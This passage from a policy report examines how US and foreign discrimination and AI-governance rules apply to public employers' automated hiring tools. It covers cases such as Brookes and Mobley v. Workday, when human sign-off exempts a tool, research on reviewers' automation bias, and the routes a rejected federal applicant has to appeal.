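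## What do age and disability law add?

An agency takes much less legal risk when it picks a scorer because it passes more applicants over 50, or more disabled applicants, than when it picks one because it passes more Black applicants. Courts judge policies that single out age or disability far more leniently than those that single out race. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that required state police officers to retire at 50, asking only whether the rule was rational. It took the same approach to intellectual disability in 1985.

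Congress's ban on adjusting test scores by group does not cover age or disability. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects people aged 40 and over, and the Supreme Court held in 2004 that it lets employers favour older workers over younger ones. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) does not let people claim discrimination for not having a disability. A federal agency still could not add five points to an applicant's score for being 60, because the merit statute requires fair treatment without regard to age.

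The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion on adverse impact covers only Title VII. In a footnote, the office explains that age is not a "suspect class", so adverse-impact claims about age do not raise the same constitutional problem. The Uniform Guidelines never applied to age or disability, so repealing them changes nothing for either.

### A test that screens out one person

The ADA binds states and cities, and the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 applies the same employment standards to federal agencies. Both bar employers from using a test that screens out, or tends to screen out, "an individual with a disability" unless the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Title VII allows a similar defence, but an applicant suing under the disability laws doesn't have to show a gap between groups.

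The employer must also make reasonable accommodation for limitations it knows about, unless doing so would cause undue hardship. If an applicant could meet the standard with an accommodation, the employer has to provide it, even when a validation study shows that the test predicts performance well for everyone else.

Group figures would be a poor guide here anyway. Suppose a quarter of all applicants pass a test and eight of the applicants are autistic. Even if autism made no difference, the chance that at most one of the eight passed would be more than one in three. The eight may also have little in common, since one may read slowly and another may struggle only with ambiguous questions.

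### The government lawyer's multiple-choice test

A British case shows how this works when a computer marks the test. In 2015 Terri Brookes, a law graduate with Asperger's syndrome, applied to train with the Government Legal Service, which received several thousand applications a year for about 35 places. The first stage was an online situational judgement test, in which applicants choose among set responses to workplace problems. In June, before applications opened, Brookes asked to answer the same questions in short written form.

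The service replied that it had no alternative format but could allow extra time. Extra time did not help with the first test, which had no time limit. The service also had a guaranteed interview scheme, but only for people who had passed all three tests. Brookes took the first test in its existing format and scored 12 out of 22. The service set the pass mark at 14 after everyone had finished.

In 2016, an employment tribunal upheld Brookes's three claims under the Equality Act: indirect discrimination, failure to make reasonable adjustments, and unfavourable treatment because of something arising from her disability.

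The service had argued that nobody could show the format caused Brookes to fail, since some people with Asperger's do well on such tests, the medical evidence was inconclusive, and few applicants had declared the condition. The tribunal accepted that certainty was impossible. But Brookes fitted the profile of people whom both sides' psychiatrists expected the format to disadvantage, and her university had adjusted its examinations for her. A course she was taking at another university accepted that short written answers should replace multiple-choice questions where appropriate. Only one of the applicants who had declared an autistic condition had passed, and the service offered no other explanation for Brookes's score.

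The last step is the weakest, because capable people often miss a pass mark by two points for no identifiable reason. The Employment Appeal Tribunal (2017) found no error in that step but said the first tribunal needed to find only that the format made passing substantially harder for her.

The service also argued that the test was justified because trainees must make effective decisions and choosing the best response is making a decision, so the skill could not be separated from the method of testing it. The tribunals agreed that the aim was legitimate but found no expert evidence that people with Asperger's lacked the judgement the job required, and Brookes could show that judgement in writing.

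However, the service would have had to mark the written answers by hand, with some subjectivity, and then compare them with computer-marked scores. The tribunal accepted this but still thought the refusal disproportionate, partly because the service had refused "on principle rather than on practical grounds". The tribunal awarded Brookes £860 and recommended that the service apologise and make its testing more flexible.

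### Games, video and AI interviewers

*Brookes* doesn't bind American courts, but the ADA directly addresses a version of its central question, whether a test's format measures something the job requires or only an applicant's ability to cope with the format. When an applicant has impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills, the employer must choose and run its tests so that the results reflect the ability being measured and not the impairment.

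An agency might score applicants for claims examiner jobs on how quickly they tap matching shapes in a timed game. An applicant with a hand tremor will score badly, even though the job doesn't involve tapping shapes. The agency would have to offer another way to show the ability the game is meant to measure. Extra time is the usual accommodation, but it makes no sense when the game measures speed, so the agency first has to decide whether the job requires speed. An applicant who processes information slowly can't rely on the provision about sensory, manual and speaking skills, but can still use the general duty to accommodate.

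Software that analyses faces or voices is harder to defend. A stroke can change facial movement, autism can affect eye contact, and a stammer changes the rhythm of speech. None of these has much bearing on whether someone can decide a benefits claim. HireVue, a large video interview vendor, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces.

An AI interviewer that scores only the transcript avoids some of this if the transcript is accurate. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint for a Deaf woman who had sought promotion at the software company Intuit. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for human captioning in an automated HireVue interview and then rejected her. HireVue denied the allegations and said that Intuit had not used its AI assessment. An agency that received a similar request could have a person ask the same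 questions and mark the answers against the same guide. As in *Brookes*, the two sets of scores would not be perfectly comparable, but this drawback is probably not an undue hardship.

Some tools could break a separate rule against giving medical examinations before a job offer. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a widely used personality inventory counted as a medical examination because it was designed, at least in part, to reveal mental illness, although the company said it had used the results only to measure job-related traits. A vendor that claims its game detects anxiety or depression would face the same objection.

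This protection depends on applicants knowing what to ask for. Brookes knew the format before she applied, but someone whose score drops because a language model penalizes a two-year résumé gap caused by cancer treatment has no reason to request anything. In 2022 the EEOC advised employers to tell applicants which traits their software assesses and how. It removed that guidance from its website in January 2025, but the statutory duties remain, and Kupor told agencies in August 2026 to check that AI-assisted steps comply with them.

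### Age in federal hiring

A separate age provision for federal agencies requires that personnel actions affecting employees or applicants aged 40 or over be "free from any discrimination based on age". In *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020), the Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that an agency breaks this law if age plays any part in how it makes a decision, even if the outcome would otherwise have been the same.

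Justice Samuel Alito gave an example that resembles an automated scoring rule. Two employees compete for a promotion, and on legitimate factors a 35-year-old scores 90 and a 55-year-old scores 85. The agency then deducts five points from everyone over 40, which lowers the older employee's score to 80. The younger employee would have won anyway, but the agency has still violated the statute by treating the older one worse. To get the job or back pay, the older employee must show that age changed the result. Otherwise a court can order only forward-looking remedies, such as an end to the practice.

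A scoring model that marks an applicant down for a 1985 graduation date may be penalizing age. The agency would argue that the model was responding to something other than age, such as older training, and the Supreme Court held in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993) that a factor correlated with age is not age itself. An agency can check whether the dates affect the score by changing only the dates on a résumé and scoring it again.

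A federal applicant has strong protection if age was a factor in the decision, but lower courts have disagreed about whether "any discrimination" in this provision includes unintended adverse impact.

### Can outside applicants sue over adverse impact?

In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed claims of adverse impact by age against states, cities and private employers, but on easier terms for the employer than under Title VII. The employer wins if it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and it does not have to show that it lacked a less harmful alternative. The Court held in 2008 that the employer must prove the factor was reasonable.

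*Smith* concerned serving police officers. Whether job applicants can bring such claims depends on the wording of the age statute, which forbids employers to limit or classify "employees" in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of age. In 1972 Congress added "or applicants for employment" after "employees" in Title VII's parallel clause, but it did not make the same change to the age statute.

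Two federal appeals courts have therefore ruled against outside applicants. In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2016), the company told recruiters in its guidelines to look for people two or three years out of college and to avoid those with eight to ten years in sales. In *Kleber v. CareFusion Corp.* (2019), the company advertised for a lawyer with no more than seven years' experience. These rulings bind federal courts in six states, including Florida and Illinois.

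The argument from the 1972 amendment is strong. The best reply is that when the Supreme Court decided *Griggs*, Title VII's clause also mentioned only employees, yet the Court described the unlawful requirements as conditions of employment as well as of transfer. But the workers who sued in *Griggs* already had jobs at the power station, so the Court didn't have to decide what outside applicants could claim. The narrower reading has an odd result for the civil service, where insiders and outsiders often compete for the same vacancy. If the same AI scorer rejects two 55-year-olds, only the one who already works for the city can challenge its adverse impact.

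On 6 March 2026, Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, sided with the applicants in a major American lawsuit over AI hiring software. According to HR Dive (2026), she relied on an earlier decision by the same court and found the EEOC's longstanding view persuasive.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software handles applications for many employers, and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

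Workday replied that it only sells software. Lin provisionally rejected that defence in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Title VII, the ADA and the age statute all define an employer to include its agents. Lin reasoned that a company can act as an employer's agent when it is given a traditional hiring function such as rejecting candidates, whether a person or a program does the work. Selling a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out people over 40 does not make the seller an agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in choosing candidates, but Mobley had alleged that Workday's tools did play a part.

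Lin supported this with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly built its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they would have no discriminatory intent, and nobody would be liable unless the vendor was.

The judge dismissed two of Mobley's theories. She held that Workday was not an employment agency because it did not find candidates for employers, and that Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. His claims of adverse impact by race, age and disability remained.

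Lin thought Mobley's 100 rejections made such a claim plausible, which was all he needed at that stage. But if each application had a 2% chance of success, about one in eight people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time, even without bias. To win, Mobley will need figures for groups of applicants.

In May 2025, the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. It covers people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened and did not recommend. Lin reasoned that the same question applied to all of them, whether the system disadvantages older people. The order was preliminary and mainly let lawyers notify possible members. Workday had said that employers rejected 1.1 billion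 applications through its software in that period.

As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, in 2026 Lin allowed a claim that the software screens out people with health conditions through proxies such as medical leave, and held that Workday could be directly liable under California law. But on 1 June the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so the applicants' experts will have to work without it. In July Lin refused Workday an early appeal on applicants' age claims.

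More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse class status for the race, sex, age and disability claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. Workday says that there is no evidence its AI assessed most of the group, that employers choose whether to switch the features on, and that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. It adds that people described the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

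This last point is a fair objection to inferring bias from a large number of rejections. But it doesn't show that the features are harmless, because most applications fail everywhere. To show that, Workday would need to compare rejection rates for older and younger applicants with the features on and off. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

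### When a public body buys its screening

Holding a vendor liable would not relieve a city of its own liability. Lin's theory adds the vendor as a defendant, and the ADA separately makes an employer responsible for contracts that subject its applicants to disability discrimination.

The vendor's share of liability may depend on who sets the criteria. If a city writes a pass-or-fail rule and the software applies it, the software resembles Lin's spreadsheet. If a language model rates the quality of each applicant's experience, the vendor looks more like an agent. A model that scores résumés against the city's own crediting plan falls in between, and no court has said whether its vendor is an agent.

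The theory is harder to apply to state agencies. States are immune from most private lawsuits for damages under the age statute and the ADA's employment rules, although applicants can usually sue for disability discrimination under the Rehabilitation Act if the agency takes federal money. The vendor, as a private company, might be the only party that an older applicant could sue for damages. But the vendor could argue that the age statute doesn't cover it, because the statute lists "agents" and states separately and doesn't plainly cover a state's agents.

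Federal applicants probably can't use the theory. The definitions Lin relied on exclude the United States, and separate provisions direct discrimination claims against the agency. An agency that buys a faulty scorer would therefore be solely liable to applicants, and could only try to recover its losses from the vendor under their contract.

Mobley's difficulties show what that contract should cover. The agency needs a record of which features were on, which version scored each applicant, and the score. It also needs the vendor's test results by age before it buys, since it may not be able to obtain them in court. Finally, it has to decide who answers a request like Brookes's. If applicants can reach only the vendor's help desk, someone there needs the authority to offer a different test before the deadline passes.

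## Does human sign-off take a tool outside the rules for AI?

Discrimination law applies whether or not an agency uses software to choose its staff. Several governments have added rules that apply only to AI or automated decisions, requiring measures such as testing before use, notice to applicants or a way to reach a human being. Some of these rules stop applying when a person plays a big enough part in the decision. An agency that has an official sign off on its software's results therefore needs to know how much the official must do for those rules not to apply.

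### Where each rule draws the line

The rule for US federal agencies comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo that officials call M-25-21, requires safeguards for high-impact AI. That means AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, a person's access to employment. Other governments have chosen different triggers:

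| Rule | Applies when | Public employers covered | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | AI output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision | US federal agencies | April 2025 |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | a significant decision rests "solely" on automated processing | Yes | May 2018 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | output serves to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion | Unclear for city agencies | Enforced from July 2023 |
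| EU AI Act | the software is intended for recruitment or selection | Yes | Originally August 2026 |
| California civil rights rules | software makes a decision or "facilitates" a human one | State and local | October 2025 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | an employer uses AI in recruitment, hiring or promotion | State and local | January 2026 |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | a system "assists or replaces" an official's judgement | Federal departments | 2019; staffing from 2023 |

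The "principal basis" test in the US memo M-25-21 predates the present administration. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, notes that the Biden-era memo M-25-21 replaced also relied on that phrase. Because the wording is "a" principal basis, an AI output can qualify even when the decision has other grounds. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also wrote that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so a human signature doesn't settle whether the rules apply.

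Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. In their guidance, European regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let an employer avoid the rule by having somebody click a button. They said that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

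The EU's Court of Justice closed a related gap in December 2023, when it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The German judges who referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The court worried that, under SCHUFA's reading, nobody could explain the refusal to the applicant, because SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

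The ruling concerned credit, but a public employer that buys scores from a vendor is in much the same position as the bank. If officials nearly always follow the scores, the scoring would probably count as the decision, even if a person signs it off. Even then, Article 22 would not forbid the practice outright, since national law can authorise automated decisions with safeguards. An applicant's consent is a weaker justification for a public employer, because people who need the job can hardly refuse.

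In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court also looked at what reviewers did when Uber dismissed drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown their role to be much more than symbolic. Britain kept the EU regulation after leaving the bloc but has since amended its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful" human involvement.

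New York City's rules use a more mechanical test. Software "substantially assists or replaces" discretion if an employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives an AI score 34% of the weight and two other criteria 33% each must commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary, but an employer that weights all three equally need not.

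Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool is covered. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found that 18 had posted an audit. Outsiders can't tell whether few of the others used covered software or many interpreted the rules in their own favor. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had surveyed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

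*BiasLab* (2026), a study of language models' opinions on workplace questions, notes that the EU AI Act classes tools intended to recruit, filter or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The Act makes an exception for tools that do a narrow procedural task, polish work a person has finished, look for patterns in past decisions or prepare for a later assessment, as long as they don't materially influence the outcome. But the exception never covers profiling, which means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as performance at work. A program that converts résumés to a standard format might qualify for the exception, but one that scores applicants is almost certainly profiling them, so human review doesn't take it out of the high-risk class.

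The EU AI Act instead makes human oversight one of the duties. An employer must assign it to trained people with the authority to act, and the developer must design the system so that these people can stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027, so a recruiting body should confirm which date applies.

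Human sign-off is also unlikely to take a tool outside the rules in California, Illinois or Canada. California's civil rights rules cover software that only helps a person decide, and require employers to keep the data for four years. Illinois requires employers that use AI to notify applicants, whoever makes the final choice. Canada sorts federal systems into four levels of impact. At the top two, a person must make the final decision, but the other duties still apply.

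A separate set of California privacy rules has the most usable definition of human involvement, although the rules bind only businesses, which must comply from January 2027, and not governments. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if they know how to interpret the output, examine it together with other relevant information, and can change the decision.

### The safeguards at stake

A federal agency whose AI is high-impact has to follow seven practices under M-25-21:

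- **Testing before use**, in a way that reflects real conditions. If the vendor keeps its model secret, the agency can submit queries and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.
- **An impact assessment** of the tool's purpose, data, costs and effects on civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
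- **Monitoring** for harm and for changes in the tool after launch.
- **Training** for the people who act on the output.
- **Human oversight** suited to the stakes, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- **Human review and a chance to appeal** for people the decision harms, where appropriate.
- **A way to give feedback**, for users and the public.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place, and must stop using any high-impact tool that doesn't comply. OMB exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out of a pilot where possible. CBS News described the Tech Force's AI interviews as a test, so they might qualify for this exemption if the test stays small and ends.

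Some crude software falls outside the rules for a different reason, which is that OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. If ICE's résumé tool only searched for the word "officer", it may never have been AI under that definition. Even so, a test on a few dozen résumés would probably have exposed the fault.

### How an agency can rebut the presumption

M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when agencies use it for pre-employment screening or hiring. An agency can decide that a particular use doesn't meet the definition, but an official has to explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision and its justification.

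OPM thought agencies were accepting the presumption too readily. Starr wrote that they had been "overly cautious" and were treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Kupor's memo of 27 August 2026 sets out how to rebut the presumption. It gives OPM's view, developed in consultation with OMB, and M-25-21 prevails wherever the memo conflicts with it.

Kupor argues that human oversight alone does not exempt a tool, because the category depends on what justifies the decision. He calls this test "functional, not formal". If an official reads the application, evaluates the reasoning and reaches a conclusion that the record supports, the justification is the record and the official's judgement. If the official only approves what the software proposed, the output is still a principal basis for the decision.

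Résumé-matching software may find and summarise the relevant parts of an application. The official must then consider the whole package, justify the result from the underlying documents, and be able to say that those documents alone would have led to the same result. The summary must identify the documents it draws on. If officials in practice just approve the output, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact.

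Starr gives the example of a check on minimum qualifications, where software highlights résumé lines but the job requirements and the résumé determine the outcome. The example is convincing for a requirement such as a nursing licence, which an applicant either has or lacks, but less so for a year of specialised experience at the right level. Two careful officials can read the same job history differently, and the highlighted lines may determine which reading an official thinks of first.

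Kupor asks for particular care when software recommends rejecting an applicant. The rationale must cite specific application material and factors from the job analysis, and the official must record an independent conclusion. An official who restates the software's rationale without checking it against the application has not rebutted the presumption.

Scoring is the hardest use to exempt, because an official must be able to trace each score and confirm that the crediting plan yields it. If nobody can trace a score, the tool is high-impact even if an official certifies the score. However, Kupor lets officials review how the software derived a score "in summary form". If the software wrote the summary, an official could certify a score by reading the software's own account of it. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memo, and a cautious agency would not rely on this allowance.

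An agency that has rebutted the presumption must still verify five things before deployment and periodically afterwards: that AI-assisted ranking applies veterans' preference correctly, that disabled applicants can get access and accommodation, that only authorised tools process applicants' data, that each hiring action is documented and auditable, and that people the agency finds ineligible can still ask for reconsideration. The last check creates no new right and only requires the agency not to obstruct existing ones. None of the five checks tests for adverse impact.

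Kupor's memo lists spotting adverse impact in completed hiring as an ordinary use of AI that is not usually high-impact. This suggests that OPM doesn't object to agencies looking for adverse impact, though Kupor doesn't explain how they would get the restricted applicant-flow data.

Critics have focused on how much the exemption could cover. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without counting as high-impact. He said agencies had already used similar logic in their AI inventories, often concluding that a tool was not high-impact because it did not directly make a decision.

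That is a fair reading of the risk, although Kupor's conditions are stricter than the agencies' logic. But an official may sincerely justify a rejection by pointing to the résumé and still have made it because the software suggested it.

OPM's model wording for the written determination has spaces for the facts of the workflow and the basis of the decision. An official could fill in both before the tool has screened anyone, so the form shows how the agency intends to review applications. Having a language model draft the explanation would be unwise, since the models tested in *BiasLab* uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring.

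If an agency accepts that a tool is high-impact, it can ask its chief AI officer to waive individual safeguards. The officer must find that a safeguard would raise the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, and must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Testing a résumé scorer seems unlikely to raise the risk to anyone's rights, so agencies that want to avoid the safeguards will probably prefer to argue that their tools aren't high-impact.

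### What reviewers do with bad advice

OPM's approach assumes that officials can form their own view of candidates after seeing the software's output. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people do this, using 528 online participants in the United States and 1,526 hiring scenarios. Each scenario included five men's résumés: two from white candidates and two from candidates of one other racial group, all about equally qualified, and one from a plainly unsuitable candidate. Participants had four minutes to pick three people for interview. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other, so the researchers counted how often white candidates were the majority.

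For well-paid jobs, participants without AI advice chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time. That rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other group. When the simulated AI's bias was milder, based on the behaviour of real résumé-matching models, participants reproduced it almost exactly.

The 90% figure corresponds to selection rates of about 95% for the white candidates and about 55% for the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. Without the advice, the ratio was close to 1.

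Even people who rated the AI's advice as poor followed it in some conditions. For well-paid jobs, they were 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates when the AI recommended only candidates from the other group. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

The participants in that study were paid volunteers with about a minute for each résumé, and the candidates were equally qualified, so following the advice did not mean choosing a worse one. *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) avoids both limitations. It tested 694 people in France who screen applications at work, showing them two résumés for a post as a human resources manager, one that fitted the job description and one that was clearly less suitable. When an algorithm recommended the weaker candidate, the recruiters favoured that candidate, even though they said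 they trusted a human expert more than an algorithm. But 35.8% chose the weaker résumé with no advice at all, so the algorithm does not explain all the mistakes.

Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 study of biased hiring advice, distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. With résumé summaries, omission is probably the greater danger. An official who compares a summary with the résumé can easily spot an invented qualification, but has to read the whole résumé to find a real one that the summary left out.

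The best evidence on the other side comes from real recruitment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The recruiters could look at a list of candidates suggested by AI, skip it, or look at it and then search the database themselves. The AI's lists were less balanced by sex than those recruiters built alone, but the most balanced lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then did their own search.

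Recruiters chose when to consult the AI, often according to how difficult the job seemed, so some of the difference may come from the jobs. The database also hid candidates' names, photographs and sex, which removed the cues that Wilson's participants could see. Jobindex's recruiters were looking for people to contact, so nobody's application was at stake. The study does suggest that AI advice is less harmful when people go on to do substantial work of their own, but checking a list of proposed rejections is a different task.

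How an agency instructs its reviewers also matters. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had people choose applicants with the help of an imperfect AI system. Those who checked its recommendations more thoroughly picked better-suited applicants. Warning people that the system could make errors led them to check more, but stressing their responsibility for the decision did not. A certification line above the signature may therefore prompt less checking than a list of mistakes the tool has made.

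Better software may not solve the problem. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment with recruiters, Dell'Acqua found that those who worked with lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance, an effect driven by the more experienced recruiters. If people pay less attention to software that is usually right, they are more likely to miss its mistakes.

### The hours that real review takes

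Suppose that 2,000 people apply for a vacancy, and an official needs 10 minutes to read each application, compare it with the requirements and write down a reason. Reviewing them all would take 333 hours, which is more than eight weeks of full-time work for one person or about two weeks for four. If the officials instead spend one minute on each AI summary, they need 33 hours, but they save the other 300 by skipping the independent review that OPM's exemption depends on.

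Software can legitimately save some review time. If highlighted passages and links to the documents cut the work to six minutes per application, the total falls to 200 hours. An agency could also review only the software's proposed rejections, which would take 200 hours for 1,200 applications at 10 minutes each. This would protect applicants from wrongful rejection, and a later test might catch the unqualified people who got through. But OPM's conditions apply to every determination, including the favourable ones.

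Officials have less room to limit their review when a tool ranks candidates, because whether someone makes a list of 25 depends on everyone else's score. An official who checks only the top 25 would miss a better candidate whose score put them in fortieth place.

The high-impact route may take less work for a large employer. An agency does most of the testing and impact assessment once for each tool and updates them later, while independent review takes 333 hours for every vacancy of this size. High-impact tools also need human oversight, but only as much as suits the use, which need not include a second full reading of every file. An agency that claims the exemption while reporting a 90% cut in screening time probably does not qualify for it.

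### What records would show independent review

Human review is meaningful only if reviewers have enough time, authority and information, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment. It recommends comparing the decisions reviewers make with and without seeing the system's output, and measuring how long they take and how often they correct the system. An agency could collect most of this data from its ordinary hiring software.

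The time officials spend on each file is the easiest measure of their review to record. If they typically spend 40 seconds on an application with several attachments, they haven't read it. A long time is weaker evidence, because an official may have left the file open without reading it, so the log should also show which documents the official opened.

The overturn rate, the share of the software's recommendations that officials change, is ambiguous on its own. If officials overturn six of 1,200 proposed rejections, either the software is very accurate or the officials are approving whatever it proposes.

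An agency can distinguish these possibilities through blind re-rating. It draws 200 of the 1,200 proposed rejections at random and gives the applications to trained raters who can't see the software's output or the official's decision. If the raters find that 16 of the 200 applicants (8%) meet the requirements, then about 96 of the 1,200 proposed rejections were wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 60 to 150, and officials corrected six. Two raters would need about 67 hours in total, and two is the minimum if the agency also wants to judge a scorer's accuracy.

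To test whether officials notice mistakes, an agency could also plant 20 invented applications with wrong recommendations and count how many they correct. This needs no second opinion, since the agency already knows the right answers.

These measures may look fine overall even when there is a problem for one group. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends checking whether reviewers defer to the software more for some groups or types of job. OPM's limits on applicant data may make it hard for a federal agency to check this by race or sex, but the agency can compare occupations.

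The strongest evidence of independent human judgement comes from having officials record their own view before the software reveals its recommendation. The file then shows what they thought without its help and every later change of mind. This order saves no reading time, but the software can still catch mistakes that a tired official makes.

OPM's model wording commits an agency to revisit its determination if tests or audits show that the review isn't working as described. For résumé matching, Kupor also expects sampling to establish that the software is accurate. But he sets no sample size, and the memo doesn't require agencies to record overturn rates, time per file or the results of blind re-rating.

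## How can a rejected applicant challenge the result today?

Even if an agency keeps careful records of its review, a rejected applicant sees none of them without asking. Suppose Dana, who has never worked for the government, applies to a US federal agency to be a claims examiner. A language model scores 250 qualified applicants, the agency refers the top 25, and Dana ranks 26th. Dana suspects that the model missed three years of relevant work because Dana's résumé calls it "loss adjusting" and never uses the word "claims".

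Federal law gives applicants several routes, but only the first in this table tests whether the score itself was right.

| Route | Who can use it | Time limit | What they must show | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to the office that rated the application | Any candidate | None in the federal rule | The rating or rejection was wrong | A corrected rating |
| Employment-practices appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board | Candidates assessed by a practice that OPM helps to administer | 30 days | The practice lacks a job analysis, is unrelated to the job or discriminates | Priority for later vacancies |
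| Veterans' redress | Veterans with preference and some relatives | 60 days | The agency broke a veterans' preference rule | Compliance, lost pay, legal fees |
| Discrimination complaint | Anyone alleging discrimination by a protected trait | 45 days to contact a counsellor, under the long-standing rules | Discrimination | The job, back pay, and often damages if it was intentional |
| Office of Special Counsel | Any applicant | About three years | A prohibited personnel practice | Whatever correction the office obtains |
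| Records request | Any applicant | None | Nothing | Documents, minus exempt material |

### Challenging the score or the scoring rule

The Code of Federal Regulations (2026) lets a candidate appeal an examination rating or the rejection of an application (5 CFR 300.104). If OPM has delegated the examining to an agency, the appeal goes to the office that produced the rating. The rule does not specify how that office should re-examine the score, require a different official to do it, or make the agency hold the vacancy open during the appeal. An applicant should ask for a person to mark the application against the crediting plan, since running the software again may repeat any mistake.

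A rejected applicant can challenge the screening method through an employment-practices appeal to an outside body, the Merit Systems Protection Board. The regulation defines employment practices to include examinations, qualification standards and other measurement instruments. The appeal rests on the job-analysis and job-relatedness requirements, which OPM kept when it dropped the Uniform Guidelines.

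The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews most Merit Systems Protection Board decisions, ruled in *Meeker v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2003) that a scoring formula counts as an employment practice. OPM had been scoring applicants for administrative law judge positions out of 100, with 70 needed to pass. After an investigation into fraudulent scoring, OPM rescored parts of the examination, and about 80% of applicants fell short. In 1996 it therefore gave 70 points to everyone who had the required experience and completed the examination, and added up to 30 more by multiplying their examination marks by 0.3. Nobody who met both conditions could fail, and a disabled veteran's ten extra points now outweighed a gap of 33 marks on the examination.

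Non-veteran applicants appealed as a group. The Board found, and OPM conceded, that OPM had done no job analysis, so the Board ordered priority for candidates whom the formula had wrongly excluded. The Federal Circuit agreed that the Board could review the formula but reversed the result because OPM's director had lawfully used a power to depart from OPM's own regulations. An AI scorer's prompt and cutoff resemble that formula, so *Meeker* helps Dana get a hearing, though OPM might defend its own tool in the same way.

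The MSPB does not hear appeals over one-off mistakes in hiring. Marcos Barabin scored 91 out of 100 on an online questionnaire for a supervisory job in the Border Patrol. The agency admitted that it had wrongly left Barabin and at least 78 other eligible people off its lists of candidates. In *Barabin v. Department of Homeland Security* (2022), the Board dismissed the appeal because it held that the error was an irregularity in the selection, not the application of a rule. The Board also had no power to check whether the agency kept its promise to give Barabin priority for later openings.

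Dana would therefore have to challenge how the model scores everyone who uses different words for the same work. Even that might fail, since the mistake in *Barabin* affected 79 people. A better precedent for Dana is the Board's rule that an agency's misapplication of a valid OPM requirement can be an employment practice.

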